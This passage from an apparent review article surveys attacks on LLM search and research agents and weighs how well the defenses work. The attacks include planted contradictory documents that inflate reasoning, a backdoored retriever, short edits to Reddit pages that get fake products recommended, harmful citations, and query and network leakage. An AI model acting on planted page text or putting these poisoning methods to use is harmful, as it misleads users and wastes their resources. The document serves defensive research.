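Accuracy rose in all ten comparisons, by 9 to 34 percentage points, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as unaffected. The planted document probably helped the models answer, because one of its conflicting claims contains a reference value, apparently the correct answer. The other claims contain nearby numbers. Accuracy was low without the planted document, so the genuine documents may often have lacked the needed fact. The experiment therefore can't show whether a contradictory document would leave accuracy intact if it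 didn't supply the answer. A useful control would be a document with the same value and no contradictions, which would also show how much of the extra reasoning the contradictions caused.

The model received the planted document in every run, so these multiples don't describe the average cost of running a deployed system. If a fraction *f* of runs include such a document and each of those costs *m* times as much, the average cost is 1 + *f*(*m* − 1) times its normal level. An attack that multiplies cost by 25 and reaches 1% of runs would therefore raise the average by 24%. The affected users might still wait much longer than usual.

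### Longer reasoning and additional searches

Zhang and colleagues' system retrieves documents only once, so all of the extra computation comes from reasoning. In a search loop, a page could also make the agent search more often, and each search would add text for the model to read. The number of searches needs to be measured separately, because an agent can reason for longer without searching again.

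*OTora* (Li, Mu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that work over many steps, though on shopping, email and computer administration tasks. The attack first leads the agent to open a page the attacker controls. The page sets a demanding problem and encourages long reasoning in later steps. Because the text stays in the agent's context, one visit can slow the rest of the run. A shopping agent based on Llama-3.1-70B took 325 seconds instead of 30 and used 9.7 times as many reasoning tokens, while its accuracy stayed near 95%.

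Attackers were less successful without access to the model's internals. Text placed in the shopping environment led a GPT-3.5-Turbo agent to open the page in 58% of runs, and the page took effect in 82% of those. Multiplying these rates, as Li and colleagues suggest, gives an overall success rate of about 48%. They report delay and reasoning tokens but no separate count of searches.

Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) counted searches directly in *Backdoor in the Loop*. Their attacker supplies a tampered retriever, the model that selects documents for each query, and leaves the agent and the document collection unchanged. The retriever behaves almost normally until a chosen word appears in the question, then favors documents that seem unlikely to make the agent stop searching.

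The experiments tested the attack at three strengths on 1,000 questions from each of HotpotQA and TriviaQA. The table compares results for questions with and without the trigger word, all using the same tampered retriever. F1 measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the reference answer.

| Strength and questions | Searches | Tokens | Time to answer | F1, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
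| Low, HotpotQA | +16.4% | +13.5% | +6.2% | −12.6 |
| Low, TriviaQA | +24.9% | +19.9% | +27.0% | −9.1 |
| Medium, HotpotQA | +49.5% | +35.3% | +46.6% | −27.1 |
| Medium, TriviaQA | +72.3% | +56.0% | +64.2% | −20.4 |
| High, HotpotQA | +78.5% | +81.1% | +80.0% | −28.9 |
| High, TriviaQA | +87.9% | +86.8% | +125.9% | −24.0 |

These increases are much smaller than the growth in reasoning that Zhang and colleagues measured. In a related test, the agent normally made about 2.2 searches per HotpotQA question, so a rise of 78.5% would mean fewer than two extra searches. No run reached the 100-search limit. The answers also got much worse, which would make the attack easier to notice.

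An attack can prolong the search even when the attacker isn't trying to. In another test, Xu and colleagues made the retriever return an irrelevant document about Pavia Cathedral in nearly every search. The average number of searches rose from 2.2 to 3.0 on HotpotQA and from 1.6 to 2.5 on TriviaQA, probably because the agent kept looking for evidence that the retriever had pushed out of the results. Despite the extra searches, F1 on HotpotQA fell from 57.0 to 28.1.

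This attacker chooses the results of every search and so has more control than someone who publishes a single web page. Xu and colleagues therefore show that bad results can prolong a search loop, but not how often a planted page would do so. Researchers could measure this by adding contradictory pages to a collection and separately recording the number of searches, the number of reasoning tokens and whether the answer is correct.

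Attacks through other tools suggest that repeated tool calls can also slow the server for its other users. In *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026), malicious tool replies drew agents into long chains of calls and halved the speed at which the server processed other users' requests. An attack that only lengthened a single response barely changed that speed. The long chains occupied 35% to 74% of the memory the server uses to keep track of ongoing text, compared with less than 1% in normal use.

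*Clawdrain* (2026), a study of such attacks, notes that evaluations rarely separate resource use from whether the agent completed its task and answered correctly. *OverServe* (2026) is stricter and counts an attack as successful only if it increases the number of tool calls and the same run still passes its task checks. Its attacker supplies a malicious tool and a matching prompt, so the test doesn't cover planted pages either.

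### Limits on tokens and searches

A limit on how much a model may write or search caps the extra computation an attack can cause. Zhang and colleagues tried a softer limit, instructing the model to be concise or to reason within a set number of tokens. They also tested a filter that scores documents for trustworthiness before the model sees them. The table gives the increase in reasoning tokens that remained with each defense on HotpotQA, followed by accuracy.

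| Model | No defense | Asked to be concise | Given a token limit | Document filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.8×, 75% | 8.6×, 70% | 14.6×, 72% | 5.3×, 64% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6.9×, 72% | 4.5×, 81% | 5.6×, 81% | 4.0×, 71% |
| Qwen-Plus | 24.7×, 78% | 3.3×, 81% | 3.5×, 84% | 4.0×, 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.4×, 62% | 5.4×, 64% | 7.8×, 52% | 8.4×, 52% |
| GPT-5.1 | 7.5×, 81% | 3.4×, 79% | 2.1×, 75% | 4.1×, 75% |

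Every defense reduced the computation used, but none returned it to normal levels. The token limit raised accuracy for two models and lowered it by up to 10 points for the other three. The filter lowered accuracy for all five, possibly because it sometimes removed the planted document that contained the correct answer. These accuracy figures all come from attacked questions, so they don't measure how the defenses would affect accuracy in ordinary use.

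A hard limit would cap token use more reliably, but it could also cut off ordinary questions. If 3% of them need more tokens than the limit allows, accuracy could fall by up to 3 points even without an attack. During an attack, the agent may also reach its limit without having an answer, as Nemotron sometimes did in Ganguly's experiment, and the attacker would then have blocked the answer instead of prolonging it.

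The best limit on searches is hard to set. Dong and colleagues found that more searching can correct mistakes, and a tight limit would remove that protection. But in the study by Xie and colleagues, o4-mini gained little accuracy beyond about seven searches, so a limit near that number might reduce its accuracy only slightly on similar questions.

Attacks can still waste an agent's resources when only its searches are limited. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) tests a defense against three attacks: text that makes the agent carry forward more and more material, oversized tool replies, and false timeout errors that make it repeat a call. A limit on calls would stop the repetition, but a single oversized reply could still use many tokens. Developers would also need to limit the length of each reply and the total number of tokens in a run.

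Li and colleagues discuss budgets, relevance filters and monitoring for unusual activity, and conclude that none fully prevents attacks that prolong an answer. An attacker could increase resource use slowly and stay below every limit. A monitor that stops unusually long runs will also stop some legitimate runs on hard questions.

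## Tests of hosted systems and records from the live web

Researchers ran the experiments with planted pages on agents they controlled. Dong and colleagues did not test commercial search products because their method alters what the search tool returns, which only a product's developer can do. Outsiders could publish false pages and wait for a product to find them, but this could mislead real users. Safer options are to query a product and inspect its answers and citations, measure what search engines return, or collect reports of harm.

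### Unreliable pages in ordinary search results

In the first of two measurements with live search results, Dong and colleagues sampled 8,933 top-ranked results for queries like those users send. Of these, 380 (4.3%) came from content farms or similar sites, which publish shallow articles, carry heavy advertising or give no verifiable sources.

Such pages aren't always false, and the count leaves out mistakes on otherwise reputable sites, such as errors in Wikipedia.

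For the second measurement, the researchers put 1,000 health questions to an agent built on Qwen3-8B, with and without search. Its yes-or-no answer changed on 46 of them (4.6%). They read these cases and found that search had often made the agent more accepting of risky or unproven treatments, after it read anecdotes or low-quality pages. They focused on obscure questions without a settled answer, which are more likely to bring up such pages, so the rate for common health questions may be lower.

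Some of the 46 changes may have been improvements, since people add search to a model partly to correct outdated answers. Others may have happened by chance, because a model can give different answers to the same question on different runs. Asking each question twice without search would show how many changes to expect from chance. The measure also excludes harm that doesn't change the yes-or-no answer, such as a correct recommendation with a wrong dose.

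### Reported incidents and company tests

Dong and colleagues also describe a developer who lost about $2,500 after using code from ChatGPT. ChatGPT had taken the code from an untrustworthy page on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the code exposed his private key, a secret that gives control of an account. They cite only a social media thread, so the incident is unconfirmed. Confirming it would require the chat log, a copy of the page from that time and a record of the loss. Even then, we couldn't tell from one case how often such losses happen.

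Pages can be harmful without being malicious. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, recall that Google's AI Overviews recommended adding glue to pizza sauce after finding an 11-year-old joke on Reddit.

After an early version of that paper became public, moderators of Reddit forums about medical supplements said that people were already posting material there to influence AI answers, and they changed their moderation in response. These reports are evidence that people are trying the attack, but they don't show that any AI product changed its answer as a result.

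Developers can test their own products in ways that outsiders can't. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released with the model, describes tests of the model's safeguards and of its safety when it acts as an agent. Results from such tests are company claims until someone outside the company repeats them. Repeating tests that use planted pages would require access to the product's search tool.

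### Harmless answers with unsafe citations

A search product can send users to harmful pages even when its own answer is harmless. In *Unsafe LLM-Based Search*, Luo, Peng and colleagues observed AI search engines quoting malicious content and citing malicious websites. In *When Search Goes Wrong*, Ou, Chen and colleagues (2025) adopt their distinction between harmful answers, harmful citations and combinations of both.

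Ou and colleagues tested four commercial models with web search: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In their method, CREST-Search, a specially trained model writes queries that look harmless but are likely to bring up harmful pages. The 1,500 test queries covered harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. Two automatic detectors checked the answers and the cited pages, and a flag from either counted as a risk.

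The detectors found a risk for 80.5% of the queries. In 74.7% of those cases, the answer was harmless and only a cited page was flagged. About 60% of all the queries (0.805 × 0.747) therefore produced a harmless answer with an unsafe citation, which a safety test of the answers alone would have missed.

These rates are for queries from a model trained to make them effective, so they don't estimate what ordinary users would encounter. When Ou and colleagues used a general-purpose model without that training, the rate was 31.1%, or 49.3% if they gave it a few successful examples. The queries also didn't always look harmless, since at least one of three detectors rated 23.6% of them toxic.

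CREST-Search far outperformed four earlier methods, the best of which found risks for only 11.6% of its queries. But those methods were designed to get harmful text from models without search, so they had little chance of finding unsafe citations.

The detectors may also have flagged some legitimate pages, such as a news report about violence or a support site about self-harm. Human ratings of a sample would show how often this happened. Running the same queries through an ordinary search engine would help show whether the language models add to the risk. They would be adding to it if they cited harmful pages that the search engine ranked low. If the search engine returned the same pages just as prominently, the problem would lie mostly in the search results, which the models would be failing to filter.

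Ou and colleagues suggest checking each page before the model cites it, which would slow down answers. The checker would also need to distinguish harmful pages from legitimate ones on the same subject to avoid removing useful sources.

*SearchAttack* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers can misuse web search to get models to produce harmful information.

### Short edits to pages that agents often read

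An attacker who wants to influence a product's answers on a whole topic needs a page that the product retrieves for many questions. Zhang and colleagues looked for such pages on sites where anyone can contribute, then measured the effect of a short addition. They call the attack WARP (Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning).

They ran 176 questions on 11 topics, including restaurants, antivirus software and how to cancel a subscription, through three open research systems: STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. GPT-4o-mini wrote the reports. User-written pages, mostly from Reddit, made up 17% to 23% of the addresses that the systems retrieved. For each page, the researchers calculated

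recurrence = number of questions on the topic that retrieve the page / number of questions on the topic.

A page that appears for 8 of 16 questions has a recurrence of 0.5. For every system, at least 10 of the 11 topics had a user-written page that appeared for two or more questions. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for each of the 11 questions in a set comparing products. STORM and Co-STORM shared 37 recurring pages, so a single edit to one of those pages could affect both systems.

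Zhang and colleagues simulated the edits without changing any live page. Whenever a system retrieved the target page, their software added about 13 words to the search result before passing it on. Each addition promoted something that doesn't exist. In one test, a sentence added to a Reddit result praised Sol Azteca, a made-up Mexican restaurant near Austin. Co-STORM then called it "highly recommended" in a report that also listed real restaurants, and cited the Reddit page.

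The table gives the results when the researchers altered one page per topic.

| System | Runs that retrieved the altered page | Reports naming the fake entity, among those runs | Reports naming the fake entity, among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The last column is the product of the other two. The paper's abstract presents 38% to 51% as a share of the generated reports, but that range applies only to runs that retrieved the altered page. Among all runs, the fake entity appeared in 22% to 37% of reports. Altering three pages per topic raised this to between 33% and 46%.

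Success depended heavily on the topic. When the systems retrieved the altered page, they named a fake roadside assistance service in 45% to 100% of reports, but a fake cryptocurrency in only 0% to 30%. Zhang and colleagues suspect the model is more skeptical of unknown cryptocurrencies. Even so, one report presented the invented BananaCoin as an "emerging" long-term investment, according to Search Engine Land's *A 13-word edit can steer what deep-research AI agents recommend*. Each topic had only a few questions, so the differences are approximate.

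The main test favored the attacker in two ways. First, the systems usually saw only a search engine's extract of about 25 words from each page, and the software always put the added text in that extract. A real attacker can't choose which words a search engine shows. Second, the researchers chose the target pages from records of the systems' searches. An attacker could approximate this by searching for related questions, but would probably choose pages less accurately.

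Another test removed the first advantage by adding about 130 words to the end of full Reddit threads. The fake entity appeared in 30% to 53% of reports when the system retrieved an altered thread, and in 18% to 31% of all reports. The added text made up less than 4% of what the systems retrieved. This test altered three pages per topic and added ten times as much text, so its results aren't directly comparable with the table.

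The researchers also tested 460 questions about supplements, adapted from Reddit posts. Co-STORM retrieved the altered text in 99 runs and named the fake compound in 46 of the 460 reports (10%). None of these tests measured how long a false comment would survive moderation or how soon a search engine would index it.

For hosted products, Zhang and colleagues counted only citations. Gemini Deep Research cited user-written pages in 623 of its 5,157 citations (12.1%), and OpenAI Deep Research in 3 of 748 (0.4%). Gemini therefore relies on pages that an attacker could edit, but the counts don't establish whether a short addition would change its reports. OpenAI's low figure doesn't prove its product is safe, since a system can use a page without citing it.

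Blocking user-written sites stopped the attack. Zhang and colleagues say the blocking makes reports worse, but a model judge's average rating fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They argue that the rating mostly reflects how well the model writes and is barely affected by the loss of firsthand advice. Readers who wanted such advice could judge whether the reports had become less useful.

Filters for unnatural text did not reliably find the additions, which were more fluent than genuine user comments. Checking finished reports was also unreliable, because altered reports differed from clean ones in only a small amount of text.

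### What a search provider can infer from a series of queries

A search agent can also cause harm through query leakage. If it works with private documents, details from them can end up in its web searches.

Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026), in *MosaicLeaks*, measured this kind of leakage on 1,001 multi-hop tasks. Most tasks combine documents from invented companies with public web pages, and the answer to one question becomes part of the next. In one example, an agent searches the web twice for the 2020 traffic growth of the company Lee's Market. The answer, 15%, is in a private document. The agent's next web query uses that number to look up something unrelated. Someone who reads all three queries could work out that Lee's Market's traffic grew by 15% in 2020, although no single query contains that fact.

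In the tests, another language model, StepFun-3.5-Flash, acted as the observer and saw only the web queries. It tried to answer questions about the private documents and to state facts about the company. A run counted as a leak if any of the observer's answers or claims fully or partly matched a private fact. The table shows the results for three versions of Qwen3-4B.

| Version | Tasks fully solved | Runs with a leak | Web queries per task |
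|---|---|---|---|
| Before search training | 48.7% | 34.0% | 3.8 |
| Trained for task success | 59.3% | 51.8% | 7.4 |
| Trained with a privacy penalty | 58.1% | 6.5% | 5.1 |

Training only for task success increased leakage. The model sent almost twice as many web queries, which gave the observer more information. The privacy penalty removed most of the leakage and kept nearly all of the improvement in task success.

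To calculate the penalty, Gurung and colleagues trained a small model to estimate the probability *P* that a set of queries reveals something private. Each time the agent sends a new batch of queries, the software calculates two costs:

direct cost = max(0, *P*(new batch) − 0.5)

combined cost = max(0, *P*(earlier and new batches) − max(*P*(earlier batches), 0.5)).

It subtracts the larger cost from the reward. Suppose *P* is 0.3 for the new batch alone, 0.4 for the earlier batches and 0.8 for all of them together. The direct cost is 0, but the combined cost is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. A query can therefore be penalized for what it adds to earlier ones, even if it looks harmless alone. To limit the calculation, the earlier batches include only those from the current and previous hops.

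The trained model still searched the web, but it named the company in 16.8% of its queries, compared with 42.9% before training. Telling the untrained model to protect private information worked less well than training, and the model still leaked it in 25.5% of runs. Combining the privacy training with a filter that removed all names from web queries reduced leaks to 1.1%, but the model then solved only 52.6% of tasks.

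StepFun-3.5-Flash also wrote the list of private facts and labeled the examples used to train the penalty, so the agent may have learned to avoid leaks that this particular model detects. As the observer and judge on 100 tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 found more leaks than StepFun-3.5-Flash in every version of the agent, but the penalty still removed most of them. The rate was 52.0% before training, 75.7% after training for task success and 14.3% with the penalty.

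The tasks were designed to make leaks likely, and the observer saw every query from one task in order, without queries from other users. Gurung and colleagues therefore treat the rates as close to an upper bound. The comparison between versions is more informative than any single rate. It shows another weakness of rewards that depend only on success, which give the model no reason to keep private details out of its queries.

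### What a network observer can infer from visited sites

Even when queries are encrypted, an internet provider or an employer's network can often see which sites a computer contacts, because the site's name commonly appears unencrypted when the connection begins. An agent that runs on a user's own computer may contact many sites in quick succession, and the combination of sites can reveal what the user asked.

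In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) tested whether an observer could reconstruct requests made to agents that visited 70 to 140 sites per request. The observer first ran agents on known requests to learn which visits tend to follow from them. It then used the names of the visited sites and the timing of the visits to reconstruct unknown requests. By the researchers' own measure, it recovered over 73% of the requests' purpose and subject knowledge. That measure scores similarity in meaning, not word-for-word recovery.

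Over several sessions, the observer also inferred up to 19 personal traits with high accuracy, out of 32 that included gender, religion and political views. The users were invented personas, whose requests may reflect their traits more consistently than those of real people. The attack still worked when 40% of the visits were hidden. It assumes that the user has no virtual private network (VPN) or other service that hides the visited sites.

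Jeong and colleagues tried two types of defense. One adds visits for made-up requests, and the other steers the agent toward general-purpose sites or its own knowledge. The defenses made the attack 29% less effective on average and had little effect on the quality of the reports.

A hosted agent contacts websites from the servers of the company that runs it, so the user's internet provider sees only a connection to that company, but the company receives the user's request. Running an agent locally keeps the request from the company but exposes the pattern of visits to the local network.

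### Planted text that makes an agent reveal its task

The observers in both studies only watch, but an attacker can also plant text that makes an agent reveal more. In prompt injection, for example, the attacker puts instructions on a page for the agent to include private information in a search or a web address. A developer can try to block this by checking outgoing requests for private information.

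An agent can also reveal its task without sending any private text. An agent researching one disease tends to follow links about that disease and ignore others, and the owner of the linked pages can see which ones it opens. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested how much an attacker could learn by planting links that prompt such choices. They tested four agents with three language models, using 500 questions from the StackExchange forums and 378 turns of conversation from invented users.

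The attack's F1 score averaged 0.89 for inferring the concepts in a user's question and 0.80 for inferring a profile of the user. F1 here combines the share of the attacker's inferences that were right with the share of the private information that the attacker found, and a perfect score is 1. Four existing defenses changed these scores by less than 0.03, because the agent sent no private text for a filter to find and followed no instruction that conflicted with its task.

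This was a demonstration on test questions, and it doesn't show that anyone has used the attack against real users. The attack works only if the attacker gets a link onto a page the agent opens and the agent follows it. The attacker needs no access to the agent or the user's network.

Liang and colleagues propose a defense in which the agent fetches a fixed amount of material regardless of the user's private information. It then chooses what to read from the saved copies, so websites cannot see the choice. This reduced both scores to 0.39, which means an attacker could still learn something.

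A developer could instead limit which sites an agent can open. This would keep it away from an attacker's own site, but also from useful pages on unfamiliar sites. The search provider would still see every query.
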